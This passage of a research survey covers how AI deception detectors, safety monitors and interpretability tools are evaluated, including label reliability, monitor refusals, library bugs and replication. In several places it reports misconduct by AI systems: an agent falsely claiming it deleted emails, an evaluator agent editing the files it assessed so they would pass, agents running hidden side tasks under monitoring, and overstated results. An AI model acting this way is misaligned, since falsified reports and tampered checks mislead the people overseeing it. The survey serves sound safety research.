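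The real figures are probably worse, because Zhang and colleagues counted hits per transcript but set the false-positive rate per neutral turn. Their transcripts average 16 turns. If each honest transcript had 16 neutral turns, each with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, about 28% of honest transcripts would have at least one. Precision would then fall to about 0.2%. It would fall less if false alarms cluster in certain transcripts, as they probably do, but a reader who sees only "false-positive rate: 2%" can't tell which of these cases applies.

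When deception is this rare, a probe that catches 56.8% of deceptive transcripts would need a false-positive rate of about 0.06% per transcript for half of its flags to be correct. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take more than 5,000 honest transcripts with no false alarms, and Zhang and colleagues had only 295 honest transcripts.

### Who decides what is deceptive

All these rates depend on the labels being correct. In AgentDecept, Gemini 3.8 Flash produces the labels. It first extracts the agent's claims and the relevant tool results, then decides from that extract whether the agent misled the user. A tool result counts as known to the agent only from the next turn. Gemini does this three times, and a label needs at least two matching votes.

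Zhang and colleagues keep uncertain cases, unusable inputs and judge errors separate from honest transcripts. GPT-6 Astra's published deception rate of 1.73% is seven cases out of 405, which leaves out 72 transcripts that have no verdict. Depending on what those contain, the rate for all 477 could be anywhere from 1.5% to 16.6%, a range that includes the published rates of six of the other eight models.

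Gemini 3.8 Flash also wrote synthetic dialogues for training the probes and was one of the nine models tested. The probe's AUROC of 0.979 measures how well it reproduces one model's verdicts, which may include that model's habitual mistakes.

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) checked their labels more thoroughly. Their judge, GPT-5-Nano, read each question, the correct answer or expected behaviour, and the tested model's reasoning and final answer. To label a response deceptive, it had to identify who would be misled, what false belief the response would create, and what evidence pointed to deliberate deception rather than an ordinary mistake. Unclear cases counted as not deceptive.

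The judge found 88.9% of the responses that a majority of human annotators had labelled deceptive, and the majority agreed with 94.4% of its deceptive labels, giving an F1 score of 0.916. The comparison left out responses that people had labelled unclear, which are probably the hardest to judge.

Even this level of agreement is too low for measuring false-positive rates of 1% or 2%. Of the responses that GPT-5-Nano labelled non-deceptive, people considered 21.5% deceptive. A detector that matched the human verdicts perfectly would therefore have a false-positive rate of 21.5% when scored against GPT-5-Nano's labels. That rate would be lower in a collection with less deception, but label errors can easily outnumber the detector's own.

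Asad and colleagues also had four judges label 600 responses using identical instructions. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same label 89.8% of the time, with a Cohen's κ of 0.80. GPT-5-Nano and Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed only 69.5% of the time, with a κ of 0.39. The previous section's formula for judge error could correct for this disagreement only if someone knew the true labels.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that testing a detector requires examples that people can confidently call deceptive or honest, and that the field lacks them. More careful labelling would not be enough to fix this, they argue, because strategic deception depends on what a model believes and intends, and the same false sentence can come from a lie, a mistake or compliance with an instruction.

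One response is to define deception without reference to intent. Zhang and colleagues label a report by whether it materially misleads the user, given the record of what happened. In one of their tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its allowance of email searches and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. They count this as falsification whatever the model intended. Asad and colleagues' rules would require evidence that the model meant to mislead before counting the same report as deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues target statements that the model believes are false, which avoids the question of intent but still requires evidence of what the model believes.

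It is also hard to establish what a model believes. Liars' Bench includes models trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely when a message contains an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. Asad and colleagues asked these models how likely their answers were to be true. Versions of Gemma and Qwen with the female-name trigger gave their false answers average probabilities of 0.84 and 0.87. They may have learned to believe these answers. If so, a lie detector would be right not to flag them, but a benchmark that labels them as lies would count that as an error. A model's reported belief may also differ from what it represents internally, so the experiment does not establish whether the models believe their false answers.

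These definitions describe different things, and a shared field called `deceptive` would combine them. A probe trained on one set of labels could do badly on another even if it had learned its own target perfectly.

### The same steps, scored both ways

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared a probe with text monitors on the same steps from BashArena, a set of computer administration tasks. In some runs, the system prompt also told the agent to pursue a hidden side task. Steps from the start of the side task onward counted as positive. To save money, the researchers ran the outside monitors only on every fourth step and the last one, so the comparison uses only those steps.

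| Agent | Monitor | AUROC, monitor | AUROC, probe | Caught at 1% false positives, monitor | Caught at 1% false positives, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.976 | 0.980 | 35% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.937 | 0.980 | 0% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.967 | 0.972 | 51% | 66% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | The agent's own model | 0.866 | 0.972 | 0% | 66% |
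| Kimi K3 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.967 | 0.991 | 48% | 92% |
| Kimi K3 | The agent's own model | 0.978 | 0.991 | 76% | 92% |

In the first row, the two AUROCs differ by only 0.004, but the probe catches twice as many positive steps. Because both scores come from the same steps, this comparison is much better than one between published scores from different samples.

The detectors still had different information, because the agent's activations could reflect the order to pursue the side task, which was in its context but which the monitors never saw. After each step, the researchers also asked the agent whether it had taken actions towards a hidden side task, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". They had tried three questions on the same episodes, and this one usually gave the highest AUROC. The results are good evidence that the complete probe set-up outperformed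 these monitors in this test, but they do not show how much of the advantage came from reading activations.

### When the monitor refuses

Some monitors did not return a score for every step. On SHADE-Arena, a second set of agent tests, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to rate 3,434 of 21,720 steps by Qwen3.5-397B, usually citing Anthropic's policy on cyber content. Opus refused about half of the positive steps but about 5% of the negative ones, so a refusal was a sign that something might be wrong with the step.

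An evaluator can drop the refused steps, give them the lowest suspicion score or give them the highest. Suppose a monitor has these refusal rates but ranks every step it does score perfectly:

| Treatment of refusals | AUROC | Positive steps caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 1.00 | 100% of those scored |
| Lowest suspicion | 0.51 | 50% |
| Highest suspicion | 0.96 | 0% |

The last row is zero because 5% of the negative steps have the same top score as the refused positive steps. Any threshold that flags a refusal has a false positive rate of at least 5%, so no usable threshold meets the 1% limit. In this example, dropping refusals, as Inspect does with unreadable verdicts, would remove half of the cases the monitor is supposed to catch.

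Hollinsworth and colleagues gave Opus's refusals the highest score. They report that treating the refusals as unflagged would put Opus's AUROC at or below chance. With refusals scored highest, Opus caught none of the positive steps at the 1% setting and 62.6% of them at the 5% setting.

A monitor can also catch nothing because it gives the maximum score too often. When Nemotron-3 Ultra monitored its own BashArena steps, it scored 1.03% of the negative steps at the maximum of 100, just over the limit. If a file stores both refusals and real ratings as 100, a later reader cannot tell whether to change the monitor's instructions or find a monitor that will answer. Storing refusals as missing values with a reason code lets the reader tell the two apart and lets others recompute the results under another rule.

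## Interpretability libraries and the replication record

Researchers can compare deception probes only if their software returns the same activations for the same layer. Most of that software comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out which internal computations produce a model's behaviour. Its researchers read activations, change them and see how the output changes. Shared libraries make this much easier, but a study that uses a good library can still report results that nobody can reproduce or that don't support its conclusion.

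### Three ways to read activations

Most open models run on Transformers, Hugging Face's library of model code. In that library, each architecture, or model design, has its own names for its parts. The list of layers is `model.layers` in Llama and `transformer.h` in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers still study.

TransformerLens originally reimplemented every architecture inside one standard model with uniform names. Researchers could write an analysis once and run it on any supported model, but someone had to rewrite each new architecture by hand. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) calls any divergence from the Hugging Face version "a latent source of bugs".

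Even a careful copy of a model can differ slightly from the original because of rounding. Mixtral sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, and a tiny error can change which ones it uses. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that, at half precision, the resulting errors in the logits (the scores a model converts into token probabilities) have a standard deviation of about 0.002.

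NNsight runs the model's original code instead. A researcher writes ordinary Python that reads or edits any internal value while the model runs, and the library works with any model built in PyTorch, the standard toolkit for neural networks. However, the researcher has to know each architecture's component names and the form of each component's output. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) adds a thin layer over NNsight that gives components the same names across architectures and runs tests when a model loads.

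| | TransformerLens before 3.0 | NNsight | nnterp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | Its own reimplementation | The original | The original, through NNsight |
| Names | Uniform | Those of each architecture | Uniform |
| Main risk | The copy differs from the original | Code breaks when the original changes | A common name points to the wrong value |

TransformerLens 3.0, released in April 2026, introduced a new loader called TransformerBridge, which wraps the Hugging Face model and needs one adapter for each architecture. It supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models at release. The old loader still works in version 3, but Larson recommends the new one for new work. All three libraries can now run the same underlying code, which removes one source of differences between their results. However, a single change at Hugging Face can also affect the users of all three.

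Such changes are frequent. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* lists version 5.22.0 of Transformers on 29 October 2026. NNsight reached version 0.8.4 on 23 November, and the package page for Dumas's library, nnterp, lists version 1.3.0. A user who combines the newest versions may therefore have an untested combination, and nnterp displays a warning when that happens.

### The change in Transformers 4.54

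Before version 4.54 of Transformers, released in 2025, a Llama or Qwen layer returned a tuple, a short list whose first item held the activations. From that version on, it returned the activations directly as a tensor, a grid of numbers. Dumas reports that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

The bugs were silent because the usual way to get the first item of a tuple, `output[0]`, also works on a tensor. It just returns something else:

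| Code | Layer returns a tuple | Layer returns a tensor |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0]` | Activations for every prompt in the batch | Activations for the first prompt |
| `output[0][:] = 0` | Sets the layer's output to zero for every prompt | Sets it to zero for the first prompt only |
| `output[0][:, -1]` | All activations at each prompt's last token | The last activation at every token of the first prompt |

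Suppose a researcher zeroes a layer's output on 32 prompts to measure how much the layer matters, and doing so correctly would lower the right answer's score by 3.2 on each prompt. After the update, the same code zeroes the output on only one prompt, so the average fall is 0.1. The program runs without an error, and the researcher concludes that the layer hardly matters.

nnterp avoids this in two ways. Its own command for reading a layer, `layers_output[5]`, returns the tensor whichever form the architecture uses. When a model loads, nnterp also checks that each layer's output has three dimensions: prompts, tokens and hidden size (the number of activations per token). Code that takes the first item of a tensor loses the prompt dimension, so the check fails. Dumas writes that these tests caught the change on the first day.

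Checking a tensor's shape doesn't establish that its numbers are the right ones. The output of an attention block, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, has the same three dimensions as the output of the whole layer, so a wrong name could pass the test. nnterp therefore runs further tests, such as checking that attention probabilities sum to 1 and that changing them changes the model's output. But nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* warns that a model may transform those probabilities again after nnterp has read them. Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks, not formal guarantees.

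TransformerLens 3 tests whether the model still runs correctly with each adapter by comparing the adapter's outputs with those of the Hugging Face model. But an adapter can read the wrong internal value without changing the final output, so matching outputs don't show that every internal value is labeled correctly.

### Subtracting the mean from (3, 1, 2)

Two correct programs can return different activations for the same model, layer and prompt. The old TransformerLens loader, for example, adjusted a model's weights to make its internals easier to analyse without changing its predictions. One adjustment subtracted the mean from the activations.

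Suppose a token has just three activations, (3, 1, 2). Their mean is 2, and subtracting it gives (1, −1, 0). In GPT-2, each later component first applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Before the scale and shift, both versions become the same vector:

(3, 1, 2) → (1, −1, 0) → (1.22, −1.22, 0)

(1, −1, 0) → (1, −1, 0) → (1.22, −1.22, 0)

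A probe usually reads the activations before normalisation. Take a linear probe with weights (1, 1, 0) and a constant of −2:

| | Original activations | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, h | (3, 1, 2) | (1, −1, 0) |
| w·h + b | 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 | 1 − 1 − 2 = −2 |
| Probability of deception | 0.88 | 0.12 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the token under one loader but not the other. Subtracting the mean lowers the probe's value by the mean multiplied by the sum of the probe's weights. The mean differs from token to token, so changing the constant b won't correct the difference. The probe is unaffected only if its weights sum to zero.

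The `center_writing_weights` setting is responsible. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, it subtracts the mean from the weights that write to the residual stream, the running total to which each component adds its output. If the embedding writes (2, 0, 1) and an attention block adds (1, 1, 1), the total is (3, 1, 2). Centring changes the two contributions to (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and the total to (1, −1, 0).

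The old loader applied this by default, together with other adjustments:

| Setting | What it does | What a reader of the internals would notice |
|---|---|---|
| `center_writing_weights` | Removes the mean from everything written to the residual stream | Different activations before normalisation |
| `fold_ln` | Moves the learned scale and shift of layer normalisation into the next weights | Different activations just after normalisation |
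| `center_unembed` | Removes the mean from the weights that produce the logits | Logits shifted by a constant, but the same probabilities |
| `fold_value_biases` | Moves a constant from individual attention heads to the layer as a whole | Different outputs for single heads |

TransformerBridge applies none of them unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which the TransformerLens migration guide describes as the biggest change in behaviour. The change is easy to miss because the old names still work. For example, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` gives centred activations with the old loader and uncentred ones with the new loader.

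Both versions are valid. In a model with layer normalisation, later components can't use the mean, so a probe that relies on it is using information that has no effect on the model's output. This is a reason to centre, but it doesn't apply to Llama and many other newer models, which use RMSNorm. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. It turns (3, 1, 2) into (1.39, 0.46, 0.93) but turns the centred version, (1, −1, 0), into (1.22, −1.22, 0), so centring would change what the model computes. For models that use RMSNorm, the documentation therefore tells users to switch off the centring step that accompanies folding.

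A probe trained and tested under the same loader usually works. It may fail if someone downloads a probe trained on centred activations and applies it to the original ones, or the other way round. The library version and weight settings therefore belong in the record with the layer number.

### Thirty research outputs

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examines how often interpretability studies hold up when someone runs their code. The researchers built MechEvalAgent, a set of AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Code, and applied it to 30 research outputs.

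Ten of the 30 came from human researchers, who had published the code with their papers. AI agents produced the other 20. Ten of these tried to reproduce a known result, such as how a model completes acronyms, and ten addressed open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm.

Bai and colleagues put every output into one format: a plan, a report, the code and data, and a code walkthrough. One agent then tried to repeat the experiment from the plan and code without seeing the report, so it couldn't copy the published numbers. Another agent compared the new results with the originals. Other agents ran the code block by block, checked whether the conclusions followed from the results, and tested the findings on new models or data. Each marked every item on a checklist as pass or fail.

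Over 90% of the outputs had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one failure of coherence, such as a conclusion that didn't match the evidence. The reproducibility checklist includes whether any block of code raises an error, repeats another block or contributes nothing to the goal. Agents often hit an error early and fixed it in the next block, so an output could fail this part of the checklist and still produce the same result every time. The 90% figure is therefore much weaker than a finding that nine in ten results don't replicate.

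The scoring rule was also strict, because MechEvalAgent ran three times and an item failed if any run failed it. If each of the roughly ten reproducibility items had an independent 5% chance of a mistaken failure per run, a faultless output would get at least one failure 79% of the time (1 − 0.95³⁰). The rule probably inflated the failure rate much less than that, because the three runs agreed on most items.

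### Fifty-one extra issues

Three of the researchers also assessed the outputs with the same checklists. Each output had one human rater.

| | Issues |
|---|---|
| Found by both people and MechEvalAgent | 67 |
| Found only by people | 20 |
| Found only by MechEvalAgent | 51 |
| Total | 138 |

By this count, people found 63% of the issues and MechEvalAgent found 86%. Some of the extra issues were serious, and the agent was often more specific. For example, in a study of how a model recognises unanswerable questions, the human rater noted that the justification was insufficient, while MechEvalAgent reported that disabling the supposedly important components had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random ones.

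But an issue that only the agent reported may not be a real fault. People and MechEvalAgent agreed on whether code was redundant in only 30–40% of cases, mostly because the agent objected to repeated blocks that people accepted. Across 30 outputs, that is 18 to 21 disagreements on one item, which could make up more than a third of the 51. An appendix also gives averages for agent-only issues that add up to 4.57 per output, or about 137 altogether. That is almost the total for people and agent combined, so the appendix may have labelled all issues as agent-only.

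Bai and colleagues report over 80% agreement between people and MechEvalAgent, and their raters gave its assessments an average score above 4.7 out of 5. Each output had only one rater, so there is no way to know how often two people would have disagreed. The raters had also built the system, so both figures would be more convincing if they came from independent raters.

People still caught problems that the agent missed. In a study of multilingual instructions, a rater noticed that a value of +0.13 for one neuron came from the translation task alone, although the report presented it as the average for the full task. In another case, a human rater wrongly criticised a switch to a larger GPT-2 model as unjustified, when the code switched only if the first model failed to load.

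When Bai and colleagues removed MechEvalAgent's access to the code, or let it read the code but not run it, its agreement with people fell to about 45% on average. The restricted versions failed too many items. Human assessment took an average of 2.2 hours per output, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes to assess an agent's work and about an hour to assess a human repository.

In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the files it was supposed to assess so that they would pass. Bai and colleagues restricted its access and used version control to detect changes. The evaluator also tended to pass an item when the checklist was ambiguous.

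### From 0.66 to 0.72

One of the failures involved a correlation that changed on a rerun. An AI agent had looked for the components that GPT-2 uses to turn phrases such as "Chief Executive Officer" into "CEO". The agent tested the components it chose by correlating logits, and reported a correlation of 0.66. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 in its replication, a 9% change that exceeded the 5% tolerance.

The cause was the expression `examples[:20]` in the code, which limited the agent's correlation to the first 20 examples. The agent did not mention this in its report, and the human rater did not notice. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and used the full data set.

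The difference between 0.66 and 0.72 is small compared with the uncertainty. If each example supplied one pair of numbers, a correlation of 0.66 from 20 examples would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.31 to 0.85, which includes 0.72. The two runs also identified overlapping sets of components. The replication therefore revealed an unreported choice, but it is not evidence against the agent's account of how GPT-2 completes acronyms.

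Error bars were rare in this collection. All 20 outputs by AI agents failed the item on statistical significance, as did 40% of the human repositories. Overall, the human repositories had a pass rate of 78.9%, slightly above the agents' rate of about 75%. The code for one human study on removing concepts from a model lacked the scripts for its attacks and probe analysis, and another repository contained a notebook that wouldn't open.

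In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe agents that propose and run interpretability experiments. They tested the agents' reliability by having them reproduce 16 published papers. Human experts and Claude Opus 5 graded the attempts. Before accepting a conclusion, one of the agents checks whether it still holds with different methods, data or models. This is a better safeguard than rerunning the original code, which would repeat any mistake in it.

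### Circuits and what replaces the missing parts

The best-known interpretability results concern circuits, small sets of components that account for a behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Kevin Wang and colleagues, 2022) described how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit it identified has 26 attention heads, the units within an attention block that each move information between tokens. It reproduced 87% of the full model's preference for "Mary" over "John".

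Researchers call that percentage the circuit's faithfulness. To measure it, they disable everything outside the circuit, a step known as ablation, and see how much of the behaviour remains. They replace the disabled outputs, commonly with zero, the average output over many prompts, or the output on a different prompt.

In this invented example, the model's preference for the right name is 3. The circuit contributes 2 and the rest of the model contributes 1:

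| Replacement for the rest of the model | Its contribution | Total | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2.0 | 67% |
| Average over many prompts | 0.7 | 2.7 | 90% |
| Output on a prompt with the names swapped | −1 | 1.0 | 33% |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how the faithfulness scores of published circuits depend on the ablation method. One of these circuits completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a gift to" with "Mary". They varied the values that replaced the model's original activations, and whether they ablated whole components or single connections between them. Scores were highly sensitive to these changes. They concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit, and that the ablation partly defines the task the circuit has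 to perform. For example, if the original activations are replaced with an average over similar prompts, that average still contains the information that the sentence is about two people and a gift, so the circuit doesn't have to work that out.

The weight settings in TransformerLens add another difference. An attention head's output can include a constant that is the same for every prompt. `fold_value_biases` moves this constant from the head to the layer, which leaves the intact model's predictions unchanged but can change the effect of disabling the head. Suppose a head adds 5 to a logit through the constant and 1 through the part of its output that depends on the prompt. Setting the head's output to zero removes 6 in the original model but only 1 after the adjustment.

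In one of the case studies by Wang, Fang and colleagues, setting the output of a single attention head in Pythia-1B to zero reduced the model's accuracy in identifying what other people believe from 0.86 to 0.34. Its general ability to predict text barely changed, with perplexity rising from 7.96 to 8.05. This is good evidence that the head matters for the task. Repeating the test with the head's output set to its average instead of zero would show how much of the drop comes from losing information about beliefs and how much from feeding later layers an unusual value.

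### The same address in two models

A common name makes it easy to look up the same layer number in two models, but those layers may serve different functions. For example, nnterp's `layers_output[5]` refers to a layer near the middle of the 12-layer GPT-2 small, but to an early layer in the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B.

Even models with the same architecture and training data differ. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI, with nine versions of each that started from different random values. He looked for heads that attend to the preceding token, using the average

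R_h = [1 / (n − 1)] Σᵢ A_h(i, i − 1)

where A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that head h gives from token i to the token before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last, n. Such heads appeared at about the same point in every version, after roughly 1,000 training steps or two billion tokens. A single curve of the maximum value against training time fitted all the models with an R² of 0.95. Their positions varied much more. A claim that a certain kind of head exists may therefore carry over to another model when a claim about head 1 in layer 4 does not.

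In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to test whether two models solve a task the same way without first working out what the method is. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its method intact. They check whether a variant's activations resemble its parent's more than the other model's. If both models use the same method, the variant should be closer to its parent only about half the time. Their score, congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if variants are always closer to their parents.

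They calibrated the score on models whose methods they had written by hand. The models checked whether a list of ten numbers contained every number from 1 to 10. Four methods sorted the list and two counted its items. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods.

On sentences like the one about John and Mary, average congruity between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier studies that found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. The result is a useful check by a different method, but it isn't fully independent, because Sun and Toneva used the earlier studies' circuits to choose which components to alter. They don't know why a few pairs across the families scored higher than expected.

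### Sparse autoencoders with another seed

Sparse autoencoders, which represent activations as a long list of mostly inactive features, raise a similar question about what replicates. Many researchers hoped that these features were the basic units of a model's computation. If they are, training a second autoencoder on the same activations should recover roughly the same list.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder to the most similar feature in another and counted the pairs close enough to be the same. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features active shared fewer features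 across seeds than an older type that penalises total activity.

"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" concludes that the features an autoencoder finds are a useful way to break activations down, not a complete inventory of what the model uses. A feature number identifies a feature only within the autoencoder it came from. Publishing the trained autoencoder lets others look up the same features and reproduce the analysis, but the features still depend on the random seed used in training.

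In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on a control set of Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. To score each feature automatically, they had a language model describe what the feature seemed to respond to, then tested whether that description predicted when the feature was active. Features from the random and trained models got similar scores.

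A random network has learned nothing, so a high score alone can't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. Features from a random network can score well, likely in part because text has structure before any model processes it. For example, a feature that responds to the word "Monday" is easy to describe, and a random network preserves enough information about its input to produce one. Features from trained models may still be meaningful, but this score can't distinguish the interesting ones from those that merely repeat the input.

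### Contrast-consistent search

In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It trains a probe for truth without any labels. For each question, the researcher writes one version that ends in "yes" and one that ends in "no". If the probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, the training loss is

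L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalizes a probe that assigns 0.5 to everything. The hope was that a model's knowledge would be the feature that best satisfies both conditions.

In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy both terms of the loss equally well. For example, let f be 1 if a question mentions a fruit and 0 if it does not, and set p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f. The first term is then [f − f]², which is zero. The second term is also zero because one of the two probabilities is always zero. The probe therefore achieves a perfect loss even though its output is unrelated to truth.

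The proof shows only that such a solution exists, and a linear probe might not find it in practice, so they also ran experiments. In one, they added a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of prompts about whether a film review was positive. The probe often learned to separate the two words instead of the two sentiments. In another, a fictional character called Alice gave her opinion of the review, and the probe could pick up that opinion. They concluded that the method tends to find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations.

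Rerunning the original code would not have revealed this, because the software worked as intended and the published accuracies were real. The weak step was inferring that the probe had found what the model knows because it agreed with the right answers on these data sets. The same doubt applies to deception probes trained with labels.

### Which failures a library can prevent

These cases involve different kinds of failure, and a common library helps with some far more than others:

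| Failure | Kind | What a common library can do |
|---|---|---|
| A layer returns a tensor instead of a tuple | Software fault | Catch it with a test when the model loads |
| A notebook doesn't open | Software fault | Little, though an automatic rerun finds it |
| A correlation uses only 20 examples | Unreported choice | Save the number of examples with the result |
| Activations are centred, or an ablation uses zeros | Unreported choice | Save the setting with the result |
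| A report claims strong support from a negative result | Unsupported interpretation | Very little |
| A truth probe learns another feature | Unsupported interpretation | Supply control experiments, but not decide what they mean |

The negative result comes from an AI agent's attempt to reproduce the circuit for John and Mary, in the collection that Bai and colleagues assessed. The agent's circuit retained −4.2% of the model's original preference, so it slightly favoured the wrong name, yet the agent reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it remembered the published result from its training data. No library could have prevented the agent from writing that claim, but a reader with the saved output could immediately see that it was wrong.

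Better tools could help most, with little effort, on choices that go unreported. Few people will write down whether they centred the weights, but software can record this automatically, as Inspect does with the settings of a test. A shared default, such as always replacing an ablated component's output with its average, would make faithfulness scores easier to compare but wouldn't remove the bias in that choice.

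A format for the whole study can expose some choices that a library can't. Bai and colleagues compared each plan with the code and found a mismatch in 23.3% of outputs. For papers written by humans, however, they had to reconstruct the plan from the finished article. Checking the code against a reconstructed plan can reveal an experiment with no code, but not a method that the researchers tried first and dropped because its result was disappointing.

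Controls are also easier to run when the library includes them. TransformerBridge can already build a model without loading its trained weights, an option intended for checking shapes. Turning this option into a standard comparison with a random network would take some work, but researchers could then repeat the test by Heap and colleagues with little new code.

### SAEBench and MIB

Another weakness was that each new interpretability method tended to come with its own test. Two benchmarks from 2025 address this. SAEBench, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, compares sparse autoencoders on eight measures. Some are standard, such as how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations with few active features. Others test whether it is useful, such as whether it separates concepts that tend to occur together or helps remove unwanted knowledge from a model. The team also released more than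 200 trained autoencoders so that others can compare designs trained under similar conditions.

Better scores on the usual measures did not reliably lead to better results on the practical ones. Matryoshka autoencoders, which have to reconstruct the activations from a small group of features before adding larger groups, did slightly worse on the usual measures but much better at separating concepts. A developer who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected them. A shared benchmark is more useful for showing which easily computed measures fail to predict practical results than for ranking methods by one average.

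MIB, the *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, covers four tasks and five models. One part compares methods for finding circuits. It measures faithfulness as

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m is performance on the task, C is the circuit, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything disabled. MIB calculates this for circuits of many sizes and summarises the results in two ways. One rewards high performance, while the other measures how far the circuit is from the full model. A circuit with f = 1.2 does well on the first and loses 0.2 on the second, because a circuit that outperforms the model isn't a faithful copy of it. Keeping the two apart avoids a confusion that a single faithfulness score invites.

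The other part tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Researchers change the candidate features and check whether the output changes as it should if those features held the quantity. A method trained with labels performed best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's neurons.

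Many earlier studies lacked a baseline like this comparison with plain neurons. The comparison doesn't settle whether sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to label, because MIB can test only for quantities that its designers specified in advance. MIB also can't remove the dependence on ablation that Miller and colleagues found. It uses the same ablation for every method, so differences in score don't come from that choice, but another ablation might still rank the methods differently.

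## Labs and governments testing the same models

Interpretability researchers usually work on open-weight models, so anyone with enough computing power can rerun their experiments. The leading commercial models are available only through their makers, who decide what outside testers can see and which safeguards stay on. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models, and both published their findings that August.

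### The 2025 exchange

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and reported the results alongside those of four of its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly, while o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI used the Claude models through the public API, usually with reasoning switched on.

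| Area | What OpenAI did | Result | Obstacle to a fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | Sent a series of user messages meant to make the model break its system prompt | Claude slightly ahead of o3 | Human testers had found these attacks by working on OpenAI's models |
| Jailbreaks | Asked 60 forbidden questions in about 20 disguises each | o3 and o4-mini slightly ahead of Claude | The automatic grader made more errors on Claude |
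| Hallucination | Asked factual questions without web access | Claude refused up to 70%; o3 gave more right answers and more wrong ones | Some models may rely on having a browser |
| Scheming | Ran 13 agent tasks with conflicting goals, 100 times each | Almost no difference between the companies | The designers had developed nearly all the tasks against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models |

OpenAI wrote that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons" and warned against sweeping claims. Claude's lead on conflicting instructions is weak evidence, because the testers kept attacks that had worked on an OpenAI model and replayed them word for word. The scheming tasks may have the same bias, in which case the near-tie understates how well OpenAI's models did. But the bias may be small, because the designers worked mainly against o3-mini, which was not among the four models compared.

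Anthropic used simulated scenarios. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* lists the problems the companies looked for, including sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), whistleblowing, self-preservation and help with misuse. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

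The two companies therefore agreed about o3 but got different impressions of o4-mini, which had resisted OpenAI's jailbreaks about as well as o3 did. These results are compatible because OpenAI's jailbreak test disguised a forbidden question, whereas Anthropic's scenarios tested whether a model would go along with a harmful project. A model can be good at spotting disguised requests and still be too willing to help with undisguised ones. A table that reported both tests in a single "misuse" column would hide this difference.

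### Settings that only one company has

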